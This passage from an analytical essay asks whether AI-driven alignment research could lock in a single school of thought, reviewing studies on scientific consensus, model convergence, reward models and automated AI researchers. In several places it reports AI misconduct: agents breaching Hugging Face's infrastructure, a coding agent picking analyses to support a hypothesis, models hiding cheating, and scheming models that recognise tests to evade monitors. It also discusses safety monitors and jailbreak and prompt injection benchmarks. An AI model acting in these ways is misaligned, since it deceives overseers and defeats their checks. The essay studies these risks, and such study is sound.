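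Greenberg's study comes closest of those here to showing lock-in, because the belief kept spreading for another 12 years after contrary evidence arrived. But he chose one claim in a small specialty, so we can't tell how common such cases are. He also examined only how people came to believe the claim, and did no experiments to test whether it was true.

### The acid theory of ulcers

Medicine escaped a mistaken consensus about stomach ulcers. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed excess acid, often brought on by stress. Drugs that reduced acid healed the ulcers, but the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped treatment. Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, had noticed curved bacteria in samples of inflamed stomach lining. He and Barry Marshall, a doctor in training, proposed that the bacteria, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, were a major cause of ulcers.

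Many specialists doubted that bacteria could live in stomach acid. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of them and developed an inflamed stomach. The experiment made him famous, but it didn't give him an ulcer, and many carriers never get one, so sceptics could still reasonably doubt that the bacteria caused ulcers.

Treatment trials settled the argument. In a 1988 trial, ulcers returned within a year in most patients who still had the bacteria, but in only about a fifth of those whose infection had cleared. In 1994 an NIH panel recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who had the infection.

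The trials were hard to dismiss because the specialists already cared whether ulcers came back and could measure this without accepting the new theory. Warren and Marshall also didn't need the support of leading ulcer researchers to get started, because Warren's hospital job supplied the samples.

The story is encouraging, but we know about it because the consensus broke. Lists of scientific mistakes leave out the ones that fields are still locked into.

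### Kuhn's defence of commitment

Kuhn valued commitment to a paradigm partly because he thought it helps a field discover what is wrong with its own ideas. Once scientists stop arguing about fundamentals, they can spend years on detailed measurements that would otherwise seem pointless. This work produces expectations exact enough that they can notice even small departures.

Mercury's orbit is a good example. By the late nineteenth century, astronomers had applied Newton's theory so thoroughly that they could detect an unexplained drift of about 43 seconds of arc per century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. A school that rejected Newton and never did the calculations could not have found the drift. Some astronomers looked for an undiscovered planet that might cause it, and in 1915 Einstein explained it with general relativity. On Kuhn's view, the astronomers' reluctance to give up Newton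 was useful too, because scientists who dropped a theory at its first failure would never learn which failures were serious.

This defence works only if committed researchers find anomalies and their colleagues pay attention to them. In Greenberg's case, commitment to the claim did lead researchers to evidence against it, since two of the six critical papers came from the laboratory that had produced the four supportive ones. But nearly everyone, including that laboratory, then ignored the evidence.

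Azoulay and colleagues give Kuhn some support. They suggest that gatekeeping might help a new field build on shared assumptions and methods, and that the prospect of leading a field may encourage people to take risks. Their results also show how commitment can hurt a field later, when outsiders with useful ideas stay away. Chu and Evans's findings are ambiguous. Kuhn would expect a mature, productive field to keep citing the same foundational papers, but the same pattern could arise because its members are too busy to read anything new.

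Kuhn's argument seems strongest where a theory makes predictions as exact as Newton's. Schools of thought in alignment research rarely make such predictions about AI systems more capable than today's, so a school could narrow the field's attention without making its own errors easier to see.

### How the AI loop differs

A scientific consensus usually takes years to form or collapse. The claim about muscle disease spread over about 15 years, and the bacterial theory of ulcers took about a decade to prevail. In the two-school model, a modest majority can become almost total in three rounds. If each round lasts one generation of AI models, three rounds could take less time than one large clinical trial, though hiring and training people would slow the loop. AI systems might also speed up the experiments that expose a school's mistakes.

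Science has many more judges than a typical training run, though perhaps fewer independent ones than it appears to have. Hundreds of authors repeated the β-amyloid claim, but most of the citation chains ran through one group's reviews. The AI loop can have only one judge, as when a single model graded the plans used to train Claude Haiku 4.5. If that judge undervalues a line of work, the research model has no other judge to submit it to, whereas a scientist can try another journal.

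The AI loop has an advantage over science because people can change its reward more easily. Nobody sets the rules that decide which papers get cited, and Chu and Evans expect reforms to be difficult. A developer can test a reward model on pairs of proposals from different schools and retrain it if it favours one unfairly. The developer could also copy Music Lab by training several research models on different panels and checking whether they recommend the same work. Scientists have never been able to run such a comparison on the history of science. But to correct a problem, the developer has to suspect it first and then decide what balance between the schools would be fair.

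Warren needed only a microscope and the samples his hospital was already collecting. Dissenters in alignment can still write papers without anyone's permission, and theorists need little equipment, but interpretability researchers are in a weaker position if they need access to a developer's most capable models. If most research also comes to depend on AI labour, whoever assigns the AI's work may decide which dissenting ideas are seriously tested.

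Human judges eventually retire or die, and the studies of star scientists suggest that newcomers then benefit. Developers replace AI models much more often than universities replace professors. But a new reward model trained on its predecessor's scores, or on papers those scores encouraged, is more like a star's collaborator taking over the grant panel than an outsider entering the field.

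## Has AI already narrowed what scientists study?

Papers that use AI cover a slightly narrower range of topics than other papers in the same science. But most sciences don't seem to have narrowed since language models became widely available, and one AI system has drawn researchers towards neglected subjects. Computer science has narrowed, though it began narrowing well before 2022. None of this evidence is about alignment research, and only a little of it involves rating research, so most of it is only indirect evidence about the loop.

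### Papers that use AI

Hao, Xu and colleagues published *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* in *Nature* in 2026. They searched 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences for those that used AI, with a language model they had trained to recognise such papers from their titles and abstracts. They checked the model's answers against experts' labels. The model identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

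To measure how much ground a set of papers covers, they used an embedding model, which turns each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. The numbers work like coordinates on a map, so papers about similar things lie close together. Knowledge extent is the distance from the centre of a set of papers to the paper farthest from it:

knowledge extent = max over all papers i of ‖pᵢ − c‖

where pᵢ is the position of paper i and c is the average position. A bigger set is more likely to include a remote paper, so Hao and colleagues drew equal samples of 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from each science, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. They found a contraction in all six sciences and in more than 70% of some 200 subfields.

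Knowledge extent depends heavily on the one paper farthest from the centre. If 999 papers lie within ten units of the centre and one lies 14 units away, the extent is 14, but without that paper it would be at most ten. AI papers also had lower entropy, meaning they were less evenly spread over topics, so the result isn't just due to a few outliers.

Hao and colleagues also studied the later papers that cite a given paper. They measured "follow-on engagement", the share of pairs of these later papers in which one cites the other (ten papers form 45 pairs). It was 22% lower when the original paper used AI, which means later researchers built on the same paper but built less on one another's work. Those later papers covered 3.46% more ground than the ones that cited non-AI papers, so the narrowing doesn't come from AI papers inspiring a narrower range of follow-up work.

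The scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times the citations, and led their first project 1.37 years sooner. Some might have done well anyway, but the advantage in papers and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers.

The study covers 1980 to 2025, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022. The most common AI methods included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and convolutional neural networks, which are mostly used to analyse images. The patterns since 2023 look similar, but Hao and colleagues call that part of the analysis preliminary. Their results are therefore mainly about tools that help scientists analyse data but don't propose research questions.

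They also compare AI papers with non-AI papers, which is different from comparing science with and without AI. Papers that share any tool probably resemble one another. A thousand papers that use electron microscopes would presumably cover fewer topics than a thousand papers of every kind, but that wouldn't show that microscopes had narrowed science. The embedding model might also place AI papers closer together because their abstracts all mention neural networks.

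### Following the data

Hao and colleagues examined why AI papers cluster in certain topics. How much AI researchers used on a topic had almost nothing to do with its earlier impact or its priority for funders, but the amount of available data seemed to matter a lot. Machine learning needs data, so scientists who use it tend to work where data already exist.

If that explanation is right, AI should widen attention when it supplies data that nobody had before. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is a good test. Determining a protein's structure by experiment is slow and expensive, and many proteins had never been studied this way. In July 2021, researchers suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures.

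Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. This could partly reflect slower growth in work on the familiar proteins, but either way attention moved towards the less-studied ones. Early-stage drug development has not shifted in the same way so far. Researchers kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate, apparently using the predictions to help.

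This is better evidence of what AI caused than the comparison of AI and non-AI papers, because the structures arrived suddenly and made a much bigger difference to some proteins than to others. It also shows that whether AI narrows or broadens research depends on the tool. In alignment, a system that made evidence easy to produce on a question only theorists had asked might help the smaller school.

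### Has science as a whole narrowed?

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared topic diversity across whole disciplines from year to year, using the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each discipline and year, they drew random pairs of papers and measured how much their vocabularies differed using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two papers use the same words equally often and 1 when they share no words. Topic diversity is the average distance over the pairs. They calculated it once for all words and once for scientific terms only.

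Topic diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics. In computer science it fell almost linearly from 2015, slowing slightly after 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute this decline to researchers converging on deep learning and, later, generative AI. AI therefore narrowed the range of topics in computer science by being a subject that people wanted to study.

Diversity in the health and life sciences fell faster after 2022, but much of the growing similarity between papers came from standard passages about licensing, data access and author contributions, which more and more journals require. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 such phrases, most of the decline disappeared. They think the rest is probably boilerplate they missed, though they haven't shown this.

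Scientists' writing did change. Of 14,484 common words, 796 became significantly more frequent after 2022, including "underscore" and "establish". So researchers seem to have used language models enough to clearly affect their writing, without a matching change in their topics.

The two large studies can both be right, because they ask different questions:

| | Hao and colleagues | Bekkerman and colleagues |
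|---|---|---|
| Papers | 41.3 million titles and abstracts, 1980–2025 | 2.5 million full texts, 2015–2025 |
| Comparison | Papers that use AI and papers that don't | Each year and the years before it |
| Measure | Distance from the centre to the farthest paper | Average distance between random pairs |
| Computer science and mathematics | Excluded | Included |

Suppose that 2% of a discipline's papers use AI, and that pairs in which both papers use AI are on average 5% closer together than other pairs. Such pairs make up only 0.04% of all pairs, so the average distance between the discipline's papers falls by 0.002%. If 20% of the papers used AI, it would fall by 0.2%. Work that uses AI could therefore be narrower for decades without a visible effect on the discipline as a whole.

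An average over random pairs can also miss narrowing within topics. If a science had 100 equally large topics and the researchers in every topic dropped all but one of their ten lines of work, two random papers would still come from different topics 99 times in 100, so the average would hardly change. Alignment research is a tiny part of the 440,000 computer science papers in the sample, so one school of thought could take it over completely without noticeably changing the average.

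### AI systems as analysts and theorists

In these large studies, people chose the research questions. In two social science experiments, AI systems did more of the researcher's job, and the findings seem to conflict on how varied the results are.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Seventy-three teams of human researchers had already tested this question on the same data, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Each AI agent carried out the whole study 20 times, from research design to written conclusion, with no memory of earlier runs.

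Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates, Codex 359, and a random sample of 20 human teams 342. In all three groups, most estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams' diversity of methods and that Claude Code exceeded it.

This conclusion is more convincing for Claude Code than for Codex. Alizadeh and colleagues coded each analysis for 174 possible choices, such as which countries to include, and measured the overlap between two analyses as the number of choices both made divided by the number either made. The median overlap was about 0.45 among the human teams' analyses and among Claude Code's, but 0.70 among Codex's. The two agents' analyses also overlapped more with each other (0.55) than with the humans' (0.38 for Claude Code and 0.45 for Codex).

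Varied methods didn't guarantee independent conclusions. In another set of runs, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to try alternative defensible analyses and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the number of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 to 18 out of 20. For Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5. Claude Code mostly reached these verdicts by not stating in advance what would count as support. At least 10 of the 12 plans that left this out led to a favourable verdict. Giving the agents a prior belief in the hypothesis, without asking them to select results, had little effect.

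The instruction was blunt, and training on ratings from one school of thought might not have the same effect. But a research model that had learned what its raters wanted to read could vary its methods and still interpret every result in their favour.

In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) gave 25 language models, 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral students the same theory-building task. Each had to predict which features of an academic paper, such as the estimated share of women among its authors, are associated with the paper discussing racial or gender inequality, and explain why. They then saw the real results and could revise their theories.

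The human theories were much more varied. In an embedding, they were on average about 2.2 times as far apart as the AI theories. On every task, a clustering algorithm placed at least 92% of the AI theories in a dense core, compared with 10% to 32% of the human ones. The humans' predictions and errors also varied more, by 86% on average. Similar prose style could make the AI theories look closer than they are, but it can't explain this difference.

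This variety helped when the researchers pooled everyone's predictions. The accuracy scale ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for random guessing. On the main predictors of whether a paper discusses racial inequality, the average human scored 0.41 and the average model 0.42. Pooling raised the humans' score to 0.58 and the models' score only to 0.48. However, the pooled humans had a clear advantage on only this one of the four tasks, and the average model clearly beat the average human on two of the others.

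The agents may look more varied than the theorists because the researchers asked the two groups to submit different things. A coding agent ran dozens of analyses and reported them all, whereas each theorist had to settle on one theory per task. A model that can list many reasonable options may still have the same top choice as every other model, and a developer who asks a research model what to study next usually wants its top choice.

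### Do language models give the same answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how similar language models' answers are. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as writing a motto, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. Answers with the same meaning have an embedding similarity near 1. For the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. If research proposals were this similar, a developer couldn't get independent opinions just by using models from several companies.

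Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request share a subject, a length and a tone even if their ideas differ. A similarity of 0.8 is therefore less extreme than it looks next to the 0.1 to 0.2 found between answers to unrelated requests. When the researchers compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. In a test by Jiang and colleagues, 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8. That is two to three times as many, so part of the effect remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

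Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues' report that metaphors about time fell into two main clusters, one about a river and one about a weaver. Among answers from 43 of the original models, 90% used the river, 3% used weaving, and the rest used a variety of rarer images. The two-cluster description was wrong, but the answers were even more concentrated than it implied.

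Neither group had human answers for comparison. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some human answers but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* now describes the unrelated answers only as a reference for the scale.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided embeddings by asking 105 models for single words. When he asked for a tree, 95% of the answers were "oak", and when he asked for any word at all, 46% were "serendipity". He also compared the models' answers with existing records of the words people give for a category, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of 20 categories. This is good evidence that models converge more than people do on simple choices. It provides little evidence about research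 proposals, because someone who names a tree has no reason to avoid the obvious one.

Prompts can reduce this convergence somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise.

### Where ratings come in

Shared data could explain why AI papers cluster, and a shared interest in deep learning could explain the narrowing of computer science, without any rater favouring a school. Much of the similarity between models may also have arisen without such favouritism. Parikh compared versions of open models saved at successive stages of training. The models moved most towards the common answers when developers trained them to imitate example answers, which normally happens before training on ratings. The later stages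 changed little.

If research models also converge because they learned from similar examples, replacing a lopsided panel of raters with a balanced one might not be enough to stop them from proposing similar work. But Parikh's test may understate how much ratings affect research, because raters have little reason to prefer one tree to another.

The theory-building experiment bears on ratings more directly. Two senior academics scored a random sample of the theories without knowing who had written them, and a language model scored all of them. The academics and the model largely agreed, and both rated the AI theories higher. The AI theories were also more elaborate. Before anyone saw the results, a typical AI theory had about seven causal paths and nearly 300 words, compared with five paths and about 125 words for a human one. The language model gave higher scores to theories with more causal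 paths, but their predictions were no more accurate.

Nobody trained a model on those scores. If a developer did, a slight preference among raters for elaborate theories could make nearly all of the model's theories elaborate, just as a small majority of raters can give one school nearly all of the output. The theories that scored best also resembled one another most, so selecting for high scores would probably reduce variety as well. The raters' scores had some basis, though, since the average model did predict better on two of the four tasks.

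Jiang and colleagues tested six reward models by comparing their scores with people's average ratings of 750 answers, each rated by 25 people. The agreement was weaker for answers that people liked about equally and for answers that people disagreed about. Some of this is unavoidable, because there is less to predict when the true differences are small. But reward models may also be giving different scores to answers that people on the whole value equally, and strong training would amplify those differences. Proposals from rival schools of alignment research could easily be answers of this kind, with similar average ratings but sharp disagreement among raters.

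Natural science papers that used AI also received about twice as many citations a year as those that didn't. A reward model trained on citations, like Scientific Judge, could therefore learn to prefer work that uses AI and the narrower range of topics it covers. Matching papers by subfield and date would remove some of this advantage, but perhaps not all of it. Scientists who use AI also lead projects sooner, which gives them more say over what younger scientists work on. Hao and colleagues didn't examine whether these leaders favour work that uses AI when they judge other people's research.

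## Would evidence correct a mistaken school in alignment research?

If the loop gave a mistaken school control of alignment research, the harm would depend on how soon experiments exposed the mistake. Experiments would probably expose mistakes about how today's models behave, but they are less likely to expose a mistake about what today's results imply for more capable systems, because the decisive evidence may arrive only after a developer has deployed one.

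### Why a mistake could stay hidden

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, argue in detail that correction could fail. They imagine a developer whose AI agents research the alignment of their own successors. For each new generation, the agents and their human colleagues produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the system, which then helps to assess the one after it.

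The direct test would be to give the new system a chance to do serious harm and see what it does. Researchers can't safely do that, so they measure proxies. They test the model for honesty, look for warning signs in its internal activity, or train a weaker model to misbehave and check whether their methods detect it. Somebody then has to judge how much the proxies reveal about the real system, and that judgement is fuzzy and hard to supervise. Capabilities research relies less on such judgements, because a developer can usually measure whether a new model is better at programming.

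Bowkis and colleagues accept that people in other sciences also judge badly and that later experiments often correct them. But they worry that in alignment, an overconfident assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error, with catastrophic results. Their argument holds only if the mistake goes unnoticed until deployment and its first serious consequence is one people can't recover from.

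Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI-written research to be harder to spot than those in human research. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a test for scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers also have less time for each paper when they have many more to read. These are arguments rather than measurements, and Bowkis and colleagues concede that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, partly because the models tend to write down what they intend to do.

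### Ten papers with one assumption

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if it contains no bad papers, because papers that seem to confirm one another may all depend on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues trace this to three sources. Agents that share weights and training data tend to make the same errors, and agents trained on the same reward model inherit its biases. Human reviewers share biases. Papers also borrow methods and frameworks from one another. The feedback loop would strengthen all three, since a lopsided panel shapes the reward model, reviews the results and favours one framework.

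They give the example of ten papers that each offer evidence that the next system isn't scheming, but all assume the same account of why language models behave as they do. Some invented numbers illustrate how much the shared assumption matters. Suppose the odds of scheming start even and each paper halves them. If the papers' errors are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%.

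Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared account is wrong, in which case all ten papers would report safety regardless. Suppose also that a safe model always gets ten good reports. The chance that a scheming model gets ten good reports is then

0.8 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.2 ≈ 0.201

and the probability that the model is scheming, given those reports, is

0.201 / (1 + 0.201) ≈ 17%

This is about 170 times the figure for independent papers. The table shows the results for more or fewer papers, and for papers split evenly between two schools whose accounts each have an independent 20% chance of being wrong.

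| Papers reporting safety | Independent errors | One shared account | Two separate accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 29% | 26% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% | 5% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 17% | 4% |

The probability never falls below one in six, however many papers one school writes. Five papers from each of two schools are far stronger evidence than ten from one, although the advantage is smaller if the two schools share a deeper assumption.

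The answer depends almost entirely on the 20% chance assigned to the account being wrong. Someone who put that chance at 2% would conclude from the same ten papers that the risk of scheming was about 2%. Members of a dominant school would presumably choose a lower number than outsiders, and the papers can't show which number is right. The right number can also change abruptly, because if a new system learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable.

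### The case that correction works

Experiments have refuted ideas in alignment research, as when they showed that penalising a model for writing down bad intentions only hides its cheating. A school that values experiments will keep producing results like this, including some that count against its own ideas, so if one school has to dominate, an empirical one may be the easiest to correct.

Critics also don't need the approval of a developer's raters. Rival companies benefit from showing that a competitor's safety method fails, and government institutes and independent evaluators build their reputations by finding problems. Bowkis and colleagues, for example, are government researchers who published a critique of a leading plan for making very powerful AI safe.

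Developers release systems in steps, so each generation tests what researchers claimed about the last. If a favoured method stops working on a slightly more capable model, people may find out while the damage is still small. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents breached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard alignment tests didn't measure most of the behaviours involved, and that the AI safety community hadn't flagged them as especially concerning. A recoverable incident revealed the field's shared blind spot. A scheming system, however, would have a reason to avoid giving such a warning.

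Finally, the agreement may be justified. If empirical methods work and the alternatives don't, raters are right to favour the empirical school, and keeping the schools balanced would waste good researchers on a failed approach.

I find no reason to dismiss any of these points, but critics can only correct what they can see and have time to check.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, of which people read about 50. Those checks look for misbehaviour rather than bad research, and people still make the final decisions about deployment. But outsiders see even less of this work than the company's own staff. The number of capable critics could also shrink. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*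 (2026) argues that as automated checking improves, people have less to gain from learning to check research themselves.

### Automated researchers with a fixed target

A developer can avoid relying on raters' tastes by scoring research on its results, as Anthropic did with the automated researchers it reported in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned a team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to each of ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour and received a score. It could repeat this for up to 48 hours.

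The score combined several benchmarks, and a method that failed to improve any one of them got zero. Language models graded some of the answers, but they judged the trained model's behaviour, so an agent gained nothing by proposing an idea that a particular school would like.

On the seven failures for which people had proposed ideas, the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea. But the 28 people submitted their 30 ideas without seeing any scores, while each AI result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore see this as evidence that AI systems can supply promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

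The agents' methods became very similar. For sycophancy, 98% trained the model on non-sycophantic answers it had generated itself. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature, so existing papers steered what the agents tried next, an influence the lock-in loop depends on.

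However, the agents weren't locked into the most popular method in the literature. On two of the failures, they switched from training on example answers to preference optimisation once it scored better.

Different starting points didn't prevent convergence either. In a test on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests), some teams had five agents that each started from a different human idea. These teams began with the equivalent of 3.7 equally common families of method, compared with 2.8 for teams whose agents shared one idea. The difference vanished within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs every kind of team was down to about 1.3. The more varied start didn't improve results. This is good evidence that convergence can be harmless, but the agents were copies of one model and read one another's findings, so they weren't independent judges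 of what worked.

Two further runs, in which a language model rejected any proposal it didn't find surprising enough, suggest that convergence may also have a downside. Chen and colleagues compared the winning methods from these runs with the usual ones in an audit, where another model invented scenarios to provoke misbehaviour. The unusual method for power seeking only matched the usual one on the benchmarks but was far safer in the audit, while the one for sycophancy did better on the benchmarks and worse in the audit. There was only one run for each failure, so the differences could be partly luck, but the method that was safer in the audit didn't score higher on the benchmarks in either case.

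### How a school's assumptions can return through the tests

Chen and colleagues chose benchmarks for failures that were already widely studied, so their list reflects what the field had found interesting. They also required each small model to score below 0.9 out of 1 on a benchmark before training, to leave room for improvement. This rule is sensible, but it excludes failures that today's small models don't show, which may be the ones that most worry theorists. They acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

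The choice of tests affects what counts as a solution, even for a single type of failure. One team developed its methods using a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. Its best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other.

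Using several benchmarks helped, and the main methods also improved scores on tests that the agents never saw. But Chen and colleagues chose these unseen tests to probe the same mechanism as the original ones. They regard lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, for example, so a fix for one may not work on the other. The results are therefore evidence that a fix carries over to new situations, but not that the researchers had identified the right mechanism.

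A school that wrote most of the benchmarks could therefore shape the research even if it supplied no raters. Its influence might be harder to spot, because a benchmark score looks less like an opinion than a reviewer's mark does. Claude models also proposed the methods, checked them for cheating, and acted as interrogator and judge in the audits, so a blind spot they share could affect every stage.

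Planting known errors in research to see whether reviewers catch them is similarly limited. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* points out that this measures only how well reviewers detect the kinds of error that were planted, not the kinds that no one thought to plant.

Tests for hidden goals can also fail because the model may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Pistillo and colleagues cite recent work in which standard alignment evaluations failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. They are arguing for more government oversight, and one such failure doesn't show that all tests are useless. But a test that gives aligned and misaligned models the same score can't settle a dispute between schools about which kind a developer has built.

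### Two papers that experts rejected

Much alignment research has no benchmark. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each run had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The original papers' authors then reviewed the results.

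The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. Only the first, about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, is close to alignment. The second was about detecting when a model that analyses tables meets unfamiliar data. The reviewers may have been biased against a different approach, because they knew that AI had written the papers and they had spent months on their own answers. But the agents' initial hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own, and researchers from any school could have made the main complaints, which were about hand-picked data and conclusions that went beyond the evidence.

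The agents handled contrary evidence well in one respect. In the personas run, the agent compared its method with a rival one, and the result overturned its paper's main claim. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to tell a better story.

The agents were much worse at abandoning an approach. Their AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the same problems as the human experts. Both agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and neither started over. In the second run, the agent tried six approaches in the first 14 hours, rejected them all, and then argued that no approach of that kind could work. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar difficulties when Kirgis and colleagues gave it the same question.

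They disagree about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or "epistemic lock-in". An agent clinging to an idea for six days is very different from a field clinging to one for years. Still, if agents like these did most of the research, they might correct individual results without changing the school's basic approach. The evidence covers only two questions, and newer models may do better. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon undergo runaway self-improvement, which could have affected how they designed and interpreted the study.

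The rejections show that experts can recognise weak AI research, but these reviewers had already spent months on the same questions, and reviews this thorough take days. Ordinary peer review is far less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers and disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. This randomness may occasionally help a minority school get a paper accepted, but it doesn't help reviewers find an error they all share.

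### Which mistakes evidence would catch

Evidence is likely to correct a mistaken school when the school's claim makes a prediction about a model that outsiders can test, and when rival schools accept the test. Examples include whether a training method reduces sycophancy, whether a probe that found planted goals in one model also finds them in another, and whether an account of a model's internal mechanism correctly predicts the effect of altering it. A panel dominated by one school might give a refutation low marks, but anyone with access to a suitable model could repeat the experiment.

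Mistakes about which failures to test for are harder to catch in advance. The Hugging Face breach suggests that real incidents can reveal them, so correction depends on the first incidents being visible and doing limited damage.

Evidence is least likely to settle whether today's methods will work on a system that can recognise tests and conceal its goals. An empiricist might expect a method to keep working, while a theorist expects it to work only until a model becomes capable enough to evade it. Both predict success on current models, so another success doesn't favour either view. Testing gradually more capable models could distinguish the two views if the early attempts at evasion are clumsy enough for researchers to notice. If the first attempt succeeds, researchers won't get any warning from these tests.

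Mistakes about which research directions to pursue are also hard to correct because a neglected approach produces no results that could show its worth, as in Zollman's simulations. If nobody funds agent foundations for ten years, its lack of achievements will look like evidence against it.

Good evidence can arrive too late to save a correct school. In the two-school model with γ = 2 and no outside raters, a correct school that starts with a 40% share recovers if evidence doubles its odds in every round. If the same evidence begins one round later, the school's share has already fallen to 31%, and the school still disappears.

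## What early warning signs would show the loop at work?

Because evidence can come too late, a developer would want to detect the loop while the minority school still has members. If the loop is at work, reward models' scores should change, papers should cluster in one school, and raters should come to prefer the kind of paper they read most. But a field that was learning something true would change in the same ways, so the developer also has to check whether the raters are getting better at predicting results.

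### Counting the schools in the output

The effective number of schools is the number of equally large schools that would give the observed diversity. If p is each school's share of the papers,

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

| Larger school's share | Effective number of schools |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 |
| 60% | 1.96 |
| 70% | 1.84 |
| 80% | 1.65 |
| 90% | 1.38 |
| 96% | 1.18 |

The effective number describes an advanced takeover well but changes little at the start of one. In the two-school model with γ = 2, the odds of a school that begins at 60% rise by half in the first round, while the effective number falls by only 5%. A developer who wants an early warning should therefore track the odds too.

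The measurement needs a sample of papers labelled by people from several schools. One baseline is the group's own output from before it had a research model, and another is the research model's output from before it was trained on ratings. The requests to the model must stay the same and leave the topic open.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the variety of a model's research proposals can depend on the request. The team gave language models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, had them write proposals, and compared these with human papers published in 2026. In one area, automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote as many proposals as there were human papers. It covered 36 kinds of task when it chose its own topics, compared with 200 in the human papers. When it was assigned topics and could consult earlier proposals, it covered 192. A developer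 who assigns topics would therefore largely be measuring the variety of its own assignments.

Text similarity needs no labels, but it can overstate or understate how alike papers' ideas are. A theorist's attack on a probe for hidden goals uses much the same words as the paper it attacks, so a similarity score would count the two as near-duplicates. Standard journal passages can also make unrelated papers look alike. Varied references, meanwhile, can hide repeated ideas. In code generation, DeepSeek's proposals with assigned topics scored higher than the human papers for the variety of the literature they cited (47 against 19, out of 100) but lower for the variety of their ideas (77 against 87).

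A likely source of false alarms is a new tool that makes one kind of study easy for a year. The count would fall and then recover, as it does with any research fashion.

### Keeping an old reward model

A developer can check whether its reward model's preferences are changing by having every new version score the same set of old research proposals. Suppose it keeps 200 unpublished proposals, half of them empirical and half theoretical. An early version gives the empirical ones 6.5 on average and the theoretical ones 5.5. Two versions later, the averages are 7 and 5, so the gap has doubled although the proposals are the same. Since versions may use the scale differently, the developer should compare rankings or divide each version's scores by their spread.

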